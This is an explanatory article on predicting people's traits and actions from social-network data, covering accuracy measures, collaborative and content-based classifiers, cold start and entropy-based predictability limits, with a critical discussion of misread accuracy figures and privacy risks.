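# Predicting what a person will do from social-network data: methods, accuracy, limits and privacy costs

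## What is predicted, from which data, and how accuracy is measured

Predicting behaviour from social-network data means estimating what a person is like, or what they will do, from the record they leave on a platform such as Facebook, X or Bluesky. Companies use such estimates to order the posts in a feed and to choose who sees an advertisement. Governments search the same records for threats. According to the systematic review *Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017), academic work on the subject goes back to about 2008, and nearly 20,000 articles in 2015 alone mentioned social media, data and prediction together. Much of this work relies on classifiers, which are programs that learn from people whose trait or behaviour is already known, such as whether they vote Democrat or Republican, and then give a label or a score to people for whom it is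 unknown.

No single number measures how well social-network data predict what a person will do, because researchers use the word "prediction" for tasks that differ greatly in difficulty and report success on scales that cannot be converted into one another. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) complain in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* that advocates of a method routinely cite its performance on easy cases as evidence of how it performs on hard ones.

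### Four tasks

Trait inference estimates an attribute that a person already has. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, for instance, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) estimated sexual orientation, political party and personality from American volunteers' Facebook likes. They compared each estimate with a profile, a survey answer or a test score that they already had, so the study did not predict future events, despite its title. Phillips and colleagues call this nowcasting, as opposed to forecasting. They treat the accuracy of nowcasting as an upper bound on the accuracy of forecasting, since the future is probably harder to get right than the present, and they note that the two overlap where a state persists, as ethnicity does. Predicting an act from a trait still needs separate evidence, because a classifier that can tell conservatives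 from liberals gives only a hint about which conservatives will vote.

Next-action prediction concerns what a user will do on the platform itself, such as liking a post, sharing it, replying or following its author. White and Shimorina (2025), in *Predicting Social Media User Actions*, describe the winning entry in a next-action prediction contest. Their system received a conversation from Bluesky, a microblogging site similar to X, and had to choose which of 12 actions a user had taken in response. White and Shimorina point out that the task was easier than in real life because every conversation in the data had led to some action, whereas the most common response to a post is presumably to scroll past it. *PsyMemBehav* (2026), a more recent system for simulating users, also starts from a logged moment when the user engaged with something, then picks the item and chooses between a comment,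 a like and a repost. Both systems therefore predict which action a user took but not whether the user will act at all, which a platform also needs to predict to rank a feed.

Forecasting outside the platform means estimating whether someone will vote, change jobs, divorce or commit a violent offence, or whether some event will happen. The link between data and outcome is looser here than for behaviour on the platform. Phillips and colleagues observe that a post rarely affects the outcome directly, since people are reacting to the world and writing about it. Forecasts do best when users know the answer. In one study their review covers, posts could be used to predict the start time of soccer matches to within eight hours, up to six days ahead, because fans and clubs announce their plans. In another, Twitter data did no better than chance at predicting the winners of early matches in the 2014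 World Cup. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines a contest to predict individual life outcomes from survey records rather than posts. It concludes that models can predict many such outcomes better than chance, but that overall performance on the data typically available is very likely to be low.

Forecasting a crowd means estimating a total, such as the votes for a party, the takings of a film or the number of times people will share a post. *A Survey of Prediction Using Social Media* (Yu and Kak, 2012) separates this "macro" level from the "micro" level of single users. Someone who knows that 30% of a town will vote for a party can get the total right without being able to name one of those voters. Crowds are also hard to predict because people copy one another, which amplifies early luck. Martin and colleagues tried to predict how far posts would spread on Twitter from an unusually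 rich set of data, and their best models explained less than half of the variance. Studies that "peek", meaning that the researchers watch the start of the process and extrapolate, get much better results. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes models that reached over 70% accuracy on four platforms using only the time an item took to reach its first five adopters. Such forecasts may be useful to a marketer, but they extrapolate from an item's existing popularity and have little bearing on what a particular person will do. Evidence on that has to come from trait inference, next-action prediction and forecasts of individual acts outside the platform.

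### The data and who holds them

Predictions use five kinds of data. Posts supply words and topics, as well as cruder features such as length and punctuation. Likes show what a person has endorsed. Connections show whom a person follows or befriends, which is useful because connected people tend to be alike, a tendency that sociologists call homophily. Timestamps show when a person is active and how fast they respond. The fifth kind comes from similar users rather than from the person. *BluePrint* (2025), which describes the dataset used in the contest that White and Shimorina won, groups Bluesky users into clusters by what they write and trains a language model to predict a user's next action from posts by other members of the same cluster.

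Some inputs exist only after the person has acted. In White and Shimorina's models for the common actions, the most informative features were times, including the time of the response the model had to predict. They acknowledge that nobody would have that time outside a contest.

The platform has the most data to predict from, including what a user saw and ignored, which outsiders cannot observe. But anyone can collect a great deal from public pages. Facebook Likes were public by default when Kosinski and colleagues wrote, and the 6.4 million Bluesky conversations in the contest's training data were public too. Companies also sell software that monitors social media. Schwenk's *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (2025) reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had bought one such product, Zignal Labs. Later that year, Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan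 To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) described the agency's request for private contractors to search social media around the clock.

The plans have since grown. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, summarises an investigation by the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found documents in which ICE planned to monitor "all social media activities" in real time, on sites from X to Pinterest, and sought contractors to write daily summaries of negative references to the agency. The profiles that contractors build can include locations and deleted messages, according to Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*. Having these records does not guarantee accurate predictions, and checking their accuracy requires some technical terms.

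### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a classifier is used to find people who will move house this year, in a town where 100 people will move and 10,000 will stay. It flags 60 of the movers and wrongly flags 240 of the stayers.

- The base rate is the share of the population for whom the outcome is true. Here it is 100 in 10,100, or about 1%.
- The baseline is the accuracy of a trivial method, such as always guessing the commonest outcome. Guessing that nobody will move is right for 99% of the town.
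- Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 60 of 100 movers, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases: 60 of 300, or 20%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that the classifier flags by mistake: 240 of 10,000 stayers, or 2.4%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.30 for the movers. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. White and Shimorina's models scored 0.88 on "follow", 0.73 on "like" and 0.30 on all other actions together, for a macro F1 of 0.64.
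- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. With an AUC of 0.70, the mover has the higher score in seven out of ten pairs of a mover and a stayer.
- Correlation (r) applies to quantities rather than categories, and measures how closely the estimates follow the true values. Kosinski and colleagues reached r = 0.43 for the personality trait of openness. The square of that is 0.18, so their estimates accounted for about 18% of the variation in people's test scores.

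The list leaves out plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, because it misleads when one outcome dominates. The house-moving classifier labels 97% of the town correctly, but guessing that nobody moves would do better. The same problem arises with elections. Yu and Kak point out that incumbents won 91.6% of US congressional races in 2008 and 84.5% in 2010, so a social-media method that called 80% of the races correctly would have done worse than always predicting that the incumbent wins.

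In the Bluesky contest, 68% of the recorded actions were "follow", so a program that always answered "follow" would be right 68% of the time. Its macro F1 would be only about 0.07, because it would score 0.81 on one class and zero on the other eleven. The organisers used macro F1 as the main measure to reward performance on the rare actions too. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that two different formulas share this name. Some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, which *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives as the common definition. Others average precision and recall over the classes and then combine the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank two classifiers in opposite orders.

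AUC does not depend on the base rate. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) shows that it stays almost flat as the share of positive cases changes, while precision and F1 move. Because of this, AUC is a fair way to compare classifiers tested on different mixes of people, but it cannot show how often a flag is right. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a paper on risk scores for criminal defendants, estimates that a model with an AUC of 0.70 has a precision of roughly 70% when half the population are true cases and roughly 25% when a tenth are.

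### From an AUC of 0.88 to a flag that is usually wrong

The formula that connects these quantities follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of the whole population that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not.

Kosinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men, and labelled 4.3% of the men as gay based on their Facebook profiles. An AUC does not determine the recall at any particular threshold, so estimating recall here also requires assuming that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. Under that assumption, Austin and Steyerberg (2012) show in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* that the AUC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative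 normal distribution and d is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.88 gives a d of about 1.66.

If the threshold is set so that 5% of straight men score above it, it lies 1.64 standard deviations above the average score for straight men. That is almost exactly the average for gay men, so about half of them (51%) also score above it. In a group of 10,000 men, 430 of them gay and 9,570 straight, the classifier flags about 218 gay men and 479 straight men, so only 31% of the men it flags are gay.

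A different threshold trades recall against precision, while the AUC stays at 0.88 throughout:

| Straight men flagged | Gay men flagged (recall) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 53% |
| 5% | 51% | 31% |
| 20% | 79% | 15% |

Real scores need not be normal, so these numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not findings of the study.

Kosinski and colleagues write in their abstract that the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and straight men in 88% of cases. They later explain that this figure is an AUC, the probability of correctly sorting two users, one from each class. Quartz's *Yes, Facebook probably knows you're gay* described the model as a "gaydar" that was "88% accurate". Readers could take this to mean that 88% of flagged men are gay, that the classifier finds 88% of gay men, or that it labels 88% of all men correctly. At the 5% threshold, the actual figures are 31%,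 51% and 93%, respectively. Labelling every man straight would be correct for 95.7% of men.

The 88% applies only to pairs known to contain exactly one gay man, and nobody supplies such pairs outside the test. This population has about 22 straight men for each gay man, so a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of straight men would produce more false flags than true ones, even if it also flagged every gay man.

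The University of Cambridge made a similar mistake in its press release, which called the inference of whether a user's parents had separated "accurate to 60%". That figure was an AUC of 0.60, which is weak since chance is 0.50. An accuracy of 60% would also have been weak, because 56% of the parents in the sample had stayed together, so guessing "together" for every user would have been right 56% of the time. In *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, Pinker (2018) similarly warns that when a hospital algorithm predicts death within a day with an AUC of 0.95, the public mistakes that number for a flagged patient's chance of dying.

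A precision of 31% is seven times the base rate, and an advertiser may accept wasting two advertisements in three. The same predictions are dangerous in a country or family that punishes homosexuality. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life even when they are incorrect.

Precision also depends on the make-up of the test sample. In *Assessing the Reliability of Facebook User Profiling*, Theodoridis, Papadopoulos and Kompatsiaris used a subset of the same Facebook data in which half the users were gay. In a population like that, the 5% threshold from the example would have a precision of 91%, a figure that would be badly wrong for the general public. Their experiment also showed that a single AUC can hide differences in reliability between groups of users. They trained 25 models, each on a random 80% of the training users, and had them vote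 on each person in the test set. The overall AUC was 0.83. It was 0.91 for the 70.5% of users on whom all 25 models agreed, and 0.57, not much better than chance, for the 11.8% on whom the winning side had 18 votes or fewer.

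## How content-based and collaborative classifiers work

A classifier can use two kinds of evidence to predict whether someone will repost a post. Content-based classification uses features of the person's own posts and of the post they might repost. Collaborative classification uses what similar users, or the person's contacts, did with the same post, and needs no information about its text. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, judge collaborative methods generally more accurate for products such as films, because past choices reflect qualities that are hard to write down as features, but consider content-based methods better for new users and new products.

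Suppose a platform wants to estimate the probability that one user, the target, will repost a new post that is about local politics and contains a link. The platform knows which of five earlier posts the target and three other users, A, B and C, each reposted.

### Turning posts into features

A classifier works on numbers, so a program has to convert each post into a list of numbers, called features. The simplest features are word counts, one for each word in the vocabulary. Programs usually give less weight to words that occur in most posts, such as "the", because they indicate little about the subject. Word counts don't record word order or meaning, so with word counts alone, "doctor" is as different from "physician" as it is from "banana".

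Topics reduce the second problem by compressing the counts. In teaching slides from UC San Diego, the counts form a table with a row for each document and a column for each word. An algorithm approximates this table by multiplying two smaller ones, which hold the weight of each topic in each document and the weight of each word in each topic. A post's 50,000 word counts, nearly all zero, might become 100 topic weights. "Doctor" and "physician" tend to end up in the same topics because they occur in similar documents.

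An embedding is also a short list of numbers, usually several hundred, but it comes from a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share no words. Averaging the embeddings of everything a person has written gives a summary of the person. Benton (2018), in *Learning Representations of Social Media Users*, built summaries of Twitter users from both text and connections, and tested them on predicting future hashtags, friendships and demographic traits. Different data helped with different tasks. For recommending friends, one of Benton's methods tuned the weight of each data source and put all of it on friend connections.

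Activity records also supply features, such as time of day. Because 23:55 and 00:05 are far apart on a 24-hour scale, programs often place the time on a circle and use its two coordinates, sin(2πt/24) and cos(2πt/24), where t is the hour. White and Shimorina encoded daily cycles in their Bluesky system, along with keyword counts and text length.

Other features compare the person with the post. For example, a program can measure how close the new post's embedding is to the average embedding of the person's past posts, and record a topic match if the two are close enough.

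### Turning features into a probability

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum, z, into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum z is the log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). Training chooses the weights that make the recorded actions most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights so that the model does not fit accidents in the data. Suppose training has produced this rule for reposts:

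z = −1 + 2 × (topic match) − 0.5 × (has a link)

The new post matches the target's usual topics and has a link, so z is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. Without the link, the probability would be 0.73. A post outside the target's usual topics with no link would get 0.27.

Logistic regression adds up the effects of its inputs, so a link lowers the odds of a repost by the same factor whatever the topic. Decision trees can represent exceptions, because the result of each test determines which test comes next. *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* (Breese, Heckerman and Kadie, 1998) shows a tree that predicts whether someone watched the television series *Melrose Place* from whether they watched *Friends* and *Beverly Hills, 90210*. A single small tree is crude, so boosting adds many small trees one after another and fits each to the errors that the earlier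 ones left.

A fine-tuned language model can take raw text instead of a prepared list of features. Developers start from a network already trained on a very large body of text, add an output for each possible action, and continue training on labelled examples. This saves them from inventing features and lets the model use word order and context. It also takes more computing power, and the model's predictions are harder to explain than those of a formula with two weights.

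### The vote of similar users

The collaborative method starts from a table of past behaviour, where 1 means the user reposted a post and 0 means the user saw it but did not repost it.

| User | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 | New post | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? | |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
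| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The similarities are cosines. For two rows u and v,

cos(u, v) = Σ uⱼvⱼ / (√Σuⱼ² × √Σvⱼ²)

where j runs over the posts. With yes/no data, the numerator is the number of posts that both people reposted. The denominator corrects for how much each of them reposts, so that a user who reposts everything does not resemble everyone. The target and A share three reposts, out of three and four, which gives 3/(√3 × √4) = 0.87. The target and B share two, which gives 2/(√3 × √2) = 0.82. C has no repost in common with the target.

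The prediction is an average of the neighbours' reactions to the new post, weighted by similarity. *Causality-Aware Neighborhood Methods* writes it, for yes/no data, as

vote = Σ (similarity × reaction) / Σ similarity

*Causality-Aware Neighborhood Methods for Recommender Systems* (2020) takes both sums over a chosen set of the most similar users. Here those users are A and B, and the vote is (0.87 × 1 + 0.82 × 0)/(0.87 + 0.82) = 0.51. Including C would not change the vote, because C's weight is zero.

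Breese and colleagues describe several refinements. One allows for people's different habits by starting from the target's own average and adding the weighted average of how far each neighbour departed from theirs. A reposted four of the five old posts, so A's repost of the new one is weak evidence, only 0.2 above A's average. B reposted two of the five, so B's decision not to repost the new one is 0.4 below B's average. The target's average is 0.6, and the corrected prediction is 0.6 + (0.87 × 0.2 − 0.82 × 0.4)/1.69, or 0.51, which happens to match the uncorrected vote. Another refinement gives less weight to items that many people chose, since two people who both shared the day's biggest news story may have little else in common. It uses the factor log(n/nⱼ), where n is the number of users and nⱼ the number who chose item j. A third raises each similarity to a power, typically 2.5, so that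 the closest neighbours count for more. This would move the vote in the example from 0.51 to 0.54.

They tested these methods on visits to Microsoft's website, American television viewing and film ratings. They scored each ranked list from 0 to 100, where 100 means that everything the person had chosen was at the top. Discounting popular items improved the score by 1.9% on average, and amplifying the high similarities improved it by 4.8%. The vote itself made a much larger difference. With one programme hidden from each television viewer and the rest known, the refined vote scored 39.5, while giving everyone the same list of popular programmes scored 13.9.

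A zero in such a table is less certain than a one. In the example every user saw every post, but in most records a zero may also mean that the person never saw the item. Breese and colleagues warn that these gaps are not random, because people are more likely to look at things they expect to like. Only the platform can tell the two cases apart, because it can log what it has shown.

User-based voting also takes a lot of memory and computation. *recommenderlab* (2022), the documentation of a software package for testing recommendation methods, notes that the program must keep the whole user database in memory and compare the target with every other user. The item-based method, described in *A Comprehensive Review on Non-Neural Networks Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Systems* (2021), compares columns instead of rows and averages the target's own reactions to similar items. Posts 1 and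 4 in the table were reposted by the same people, so their cosine is 1, and someone who reposted one of them will probably repost the other.

### The vote of contacts

A contact is an account that the user follows, befriends, mentions or messages. Macskassy and Provost (2007), in *Classification in Networked Data*, define a classifier that uses nothing except contacts. The probability that person i belongs to class c is

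P(i is in c) = (1/Z) Σ wᵢⱼ × P(j is in c)

where j runs over the contacts of i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie, and Z is the sum of the weights. Suppose the target has exchanged six messages with one contact, three with another and one with a third, and only the first has reposted the new post. The contact vote is then 6/10, or 0.6.

A vote of a person's contacts has the same form as the vote of similar users, but the weights come from relationships instead of shared behaviour. The method therefore depends on homophily, the tendency of connected people to be alike. When a contact's own class is unknown, the program gives them a starting estimate, such as the base rate, then repeatedly recalculates the estimates from each person's contacts until they settle. Macskassy and Provost describe an equivalent method for telephone fraud, in which a random walk starts at the account in question and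 follows links, favouring the strong ones. The account's score is the probability that the walk reaches a known fraudulent account before a known honest one. The method did well enough on twelve benchmark datasets that they recommend it as a baseline for more elaborate network classifiers.

Collaborative classifiers can also use connections to find similar users. *Utilizing Online Social Network and Location-Based Data to Recommend Products and Categories* (Lacic, Kowald and colleagues, 2014) predicted purchases by 7,029 users of the virtual world SecondLife. One of its similarity measures, Jaccard's coefficient, divides the number of contacts two people share by the number of different contacts they have between them. Another, Adamic–Adar, adds up 1/log(number of contacts) over the shared contacts, so a shared contact with ten contacts counts four times as much as one with 10,000. Similarities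 from the social network predicted products more accurately than those from purchases or locations. One likely reason is that the average product had only 1.29 purchases, so two users' shopping histories seldom overlapped.

### Sorting users into types

Instead of finding neighbours for each person, a program can sort everyone into a few types in advance. In the version that Breese and colleagues tested, each person belongs to one hidden type, and each type has its own rate of choosing each item:

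P(repost) = Σ P(type | past behaviour) × P(repost | type)

If the target's history makes type 1 80% likely and type 2 20% likely, and the two types repost the new post at rates of 70% and 10%, the predicted chance of a repost is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The algorithm learns the types without labels, by alternating between guessing each person's type from the current rates and re-estimating the rates from those guesses.

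Predicting from a person's type takes little computation, but it ignores most of the differences between people. Breese and colleagues' algorithm found three types among the television viewers. On the test with one hidden programme it scored 16.5, not far above the popularity list and less than half the score of the neighbour vote. One version of the Bluesky dataset *BluePrint* groups 236,331 users into 25 clusters, an average of about 9,450 people each. A classifier that knows only a person's cluster can give at most 25 different answers about the same post.

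### Matrix factorisation

Neighbour methods work poorly when the table of users and items is mostly empty, because few pairs of users have reacted to the same things. In 2006, for example, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released a dataset for a public contest. It held over 100 million ratings of more than 17,000 films by about 500,000 customers, but these filled only about 1.2% of the table.

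Matrix factorisation compresses the table the way topics compress word counts, with users in place of documents and items in place of words. It gives each user u a short list of numbers pᵤ and each item i a list qᵢ of the same length. The prediction is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the entries stand for politics and sport, a user with (0.9, 0.1) and a post with (0.8, 0.2) give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With 100 entries per list, the Netflix table of 8.5 billion cells shrinks to about 52 million numbers.

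Koren and colleagues add terms for effects that have nothing to do with the match between a user and an item:

predicted rating = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + pᵤ · qᵢ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how far the item stands above or below it, and bᵤ is how generous the user is. In their example the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer called Joe gives 0.3 less, so the estimate before considering Joe's taste is 3.9. The algorithm finds all the numbers by minimising the squared errors on the known ratings plus a penalty:

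Σ (rating − prediction)² + λ(|pᵤ|² + |qᵢ|² + bᵤ² + bᵢ²)

It can do this by going through the known ratings one at a time, computing the error for each and slightly adjusting the numbers involved to reduce it. The penalty pulls these numbers towards zero, with a strength set by the constant λ, which stops a user with three ratings from getting an extreme profile.

Nobody specifies in advance what each dimension should mean. When Koren and colleagues plotted the strongest dimension in the Netflix data, they found lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other, although the program had no information about genre or cast. A dimension learned from likes on a social network may similarly track age or politics, even if the platform never asked users about either.

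The gains in accuracy were modest. Netflix's own system had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.951 stars, and the contest offered $1 million for reducing it by 10%. In 2008 the best entry, which combined over 100 sets of predictions, reduced this error by 9.46%, or about 0.09 stars.

Unlike with star ratings, a platform has to infer people's preferences from their likes and reposts. Koren and colleagues assign a level of confidence to each observation. Someone may watch a programme once by accident, but a person who watches it every week probably likes it.

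### Timelines as sequences

The methods so far ignore the order of a person's past actions. Rearranging the five old posts in the table, in the same way for every user, would not change any of the cosines. But tastes change, and recent behaviour may matter more. Koren and colleagues account for this by letting the user's biases and the list pᵤ change over time, while the item's list stays fixed.

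A sequence model takes the timeline itself as input, as a list of items, actions and times with the oldest first. It learns to predict each entry from the ones before it, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models and some feed-ranking systems, calculate how much weight to give each earlier entry in a prediction. The target's repost a month ago of a story about the same local dispute can then count for more than a like for a cat picture this morning.

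Long timelines take a lot of computation to process, so some systems select from them. *PsyMemBehav* retrieves a memory of the user's behaviour from before the moment of prediction and combines it with the user's profile, the current thread, and the posts and comments the user could respond to. The time limit is essential. If the input included a later reply in which the target thanked the author for the article, it would reveal the answer. This is data leakage, the use of information in a test that would not be available when a real prediction is made.

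### Cold start

Collaborative methods fail for new users and new items because there is no history to compare. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

A new user has an empty row in the table. Their cosine with every other user is zero divided by zero, so they have no neighbours. In matrix factorisation, no known rating involves the new user, so only the penalty determines pᵤ and bᵤ, and it is smallest when both are zero. The prediction is then μ + bᵢ, so the system recommends the same popular items to every new user. A new item has an empty column, so neighbour methods have no reactions to predict from, and factorisation predicts the same value for every new item for a given user. This matters more for a social feed than for a film catalogue, because films attract ratings for years while most posts are new when people see them.

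Collaborative methods can work with little history. Breese and colleagues tested them using only two, five or ten of each person's past choices. On film ratings, the refined vote scored 41.6 with two known ratings, against 30.8 for the popularity list, and 41.5 against 28.0 with ten. (Scores are comparable only within a test, because some people had too few ratings to be included in the larger ones.) Predicting exact ratings needed more data. The basic vote's average error, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 1.26 with two known ratings to 0.99 with all but one known. More complex models can do poorly with short histories. A network of decision trees, which was among the best methods when histories were long, scored only 28.6 on the film lists with two known ratings, worse than recommending popular films to everyone.

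The usual remedy is to use other information about the person. Sedhain, Sanner and colleagues (2013), in *Social Affinity Filtering*, built a Facebook app that showed people links and recorded whether they liked or disliked each one. Their classifier had a yes/no feature for each Facebook page: whether the target user liked the page and someone else who liked the page had also liked the link. Logistic regression learned a weight for each page. Because the weights are for pages and not people, the model can make predictions for someone who has never judged a link. Pages, groups and favourites with few members were the most informative, for the same reason that unpopular items are informative in the neighbour vote.

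To test this, Sedhain and colleagues withheld a tenth of the users at a time and trained on the rest. Accuracy on the withheld users was significantly better than always guessing "dislike", the more common answer, which was right 54% of the time. It was also close to the accuracy the model reached after seeing some of those users' own judgements. The researchers point out that nearest-neighbour voting and standard matrix factorisation cannot beat the constant guess for users with no past judgements. The evidence is limited because only 119 people installed the app, after a recruitment drive at one university. The method also needs a new user to have liked some pages and a link to have votes from other users.

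### Combining the two

Content-based features exist as soon as someone writes a post, so hybrid systems use them to fill gaps in collaborative data. A simple way to combine two probabilities is to average their log-odds. In the example, the content score of 0.62 has log-odds of 0.50, and the vote of 0.51 has log-odds of 0.06. The average is 0.28, or a probability of 0.57.

Nearly all of that comes from the content score. The topic match contributed most, and without it the combined probability would have been 0.33. Removing the link would have raised the probability to 0.63. The vote supplied almost no information, because the two nearest neighbours disagreed and had nearly equal weights. If B had reposted the post and A had not, the result would still have been 0.55. The vote did pull the content score towards one half.

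Plain averaging treats an uninformative vote as evidence for a probability of 50%. If people repost only 2% of what they see, such a vote should leave the estimate near 2%. A unanimous vote gives a probability of exactly 1, which has infinite log-odds, and two neighbours who agree don't justify that certainty. Designers can avoid both problems by adding imaginary neighbours who behave at the base rate and by feeding the vote into the logistic regression as another feature, so that training sets its weight. White and Shimorina's system instead relies on the vote where users in the same cluster largely agree, and otherwise uses boosted trees and a neural network.

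An earlier hybrid matched people by the course of their illness. In *Forecasting User Interests Through Topic Tag Predictions in Online Health Communities*, Adishesha, Jakielaszek and colleagues (2022) tried to predict the tags on a user's next post in three lung-cancer communities on the site HealthUnlocked. Tags are keywords that users attach to their posts, such as "chemotherapy" or the name of a drug. The data were posts written between 2011 and 2020 by 1,032 patients and carers. The researchers reasoned that people at the same stage of the same disease would want to know similar things, so the questions of someone further along could help predict those of someone at an earlier stage.

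The content-based part was Bio-BERT, a language model trained on medical text, which generated new tags from the user's profile, recent posts and the tags on those posts. Its F1 score for three predicted tags was 0.350 with only the profile, 0.476 with posts added, and 0.586 with the posts' tags added as well. Using the three latest posts gave the best results, while using only the latest one gave 0.491 and using five gave 0.527.

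For the collaborative part, another model sorted the words of each profile into a 13-column timeline of past, present and expected future events. The program found the three users with the most similar timelines and added their earlier tags to the input. Adishesha and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing the three:

| Whose tags the model also received | F1 for three predicted tags |
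|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.586 |
| Three random users | 0.517 |
| Three users from the same cluster of profiles (k-means, based on word counts) | 0.558 |
| Three users with similar profiles (Bio-BERT embeddings) | 0.620 |
| Three users with similar illness timelines | 0.654 |

Information from other people helped only when the match was good. Random users and the crude clusters both made the predictions worse than having no neighbours. Matching by embeddings and arranging the profiles as timelines each accounted for half of the total gain of 0.068. F1 fell only from 0.654 to 0.650 when the researchers deleted the two most frequent tags from the data, so the model was not just repeating the most common tags.

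The absolute scores are probably too high, however. The researchers cut the users' timelines into 10,791 pairs, each with some history and the tags of the post that followed, and randomly assigned the pairs to training or testing. One user's pairs could end up in both. In their illustration, a timeline with three posts yields six pairs, so some pairs must have the same answer, and a test answer could have appeared in the training data. This leakage affects every row of the table, which makes the comparison between rows more trustworthy than any single score. Putting all of a user's pairs in either training or testing would show how much of the gain remains for users who were not in the training data.

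## Estimates of how predictable a person could be

A classifier may do badly because the method is poor or because the data do not contain the answer. To separate the two, some researchers estimate a predictability limit, an upper bound on the accuracy that any method could reach from given data. They measure how repetitive a person's record is and convert the result into a maximum accuracy, without building a classifier. The best-known result for social media, that a person's contacts hold about 95% of the information needed to predict that person, is based on predicting the next word in the person's posts. Posts by random strangers provide most of that information too.

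### From entropy to a maximum accuracy

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A person who is equally likely to be in any of eight places has an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes/no questions are enough to find them. If some places are more likely than others, the entropy is lower. The entropy rate of a sequence, such as the words a person posts over several years, is the average uncertainty about the next item for someone who has seen all the earlier ones. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy rate. An entropy rate of 6.6 bits gives a perplexity of 97, which means the next word is as uncertain as a random draw from 97 equally likely words.

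Fano's inequality, a theorem in information theory, turns an entropy rate S into a maximum accuracy Π. With N possible items, Π is the solution of

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). The right-hand side is the largest uncertainty that an ideal guesser with accuracy Π could face. H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. A wrong guess, which has probability 1 − Π, leaves N − 1 other items, and telling them apart takes log₂(N − 1) bits if they are all equally likely. Real alternatives are not equally likely, so the true uncertainty is usually smaller. Since the right-hand side falls as Π rises, nobody can be more accurate than the solution and still face an uncertainty of S.

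With an entropy rate of 6.6 bits and a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the maximum accuracy Π is about 54%. At Π = 0.54, H(Π) is almost exactly 1 bit and the second term, (1 − Π) log₂(4,999), is 0.46 × 12.29 = 5.65. Their sum, 6.65, is slightly too high, and raising Π to 0.544 brings it down to 6.60.

This is only an upper limit. A person who picked each word at random from a list of 97 equally likely words would also have an entropy rate of 6.6 bits, but the best possible guess of the next word would be right about 1% of the time.

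Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers estimate the entropy rate from repetition. For each position in a text, a program finds the shortest run of words that starts there and has not appeared earlier. If someone writes "I am going home" and later "I am going out", the run starting at the second "I" is four words long, because the first three words repeat. The estimate for a text of L words is

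entropy rate ≈ log₂(L) / (average length of the runs)

File compression algorithms of the Lempel–Ziv family use the same kind of repetition. The estimate provably approaches the true entropy rate as the text grows if the process generating the text is stationary, meaning its statistical properties do not change over time. The proof does not guarantee that any particular text is long enough for an accurate estimate.

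### Twitter users and their contacts

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, applied this method to Twitter. They randomly sampled people who posted in English and had 50 to 500 followers, and kept 927 after removing probable bots and company accounts. For each person, they found the 15 accounts the person mentioned most often, and collected up to 3,200 posts per account, 30.9 million in all. They left out retweets, links and most punctuation, and joined each user's posts into one text.

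The typical person had written about 26,800 words, with a vocabulary of about 5,200. The average entropy rate was 6.6 bits and the mean predictability about 53%, close to the worked example. The base-2 logarithm of 26,800 is 14.7, so an entropy rate of 6.6 bits means that the average run was 2.2 words. People repeated their own earlier phrases for little more than a word at a time. On average, the tweets were as predictable as published prose, though individuals varied more. The same method gave 5.9 bits for Ernest Hemingway's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* and 7.1 for James Joyce's *Ulysses*.

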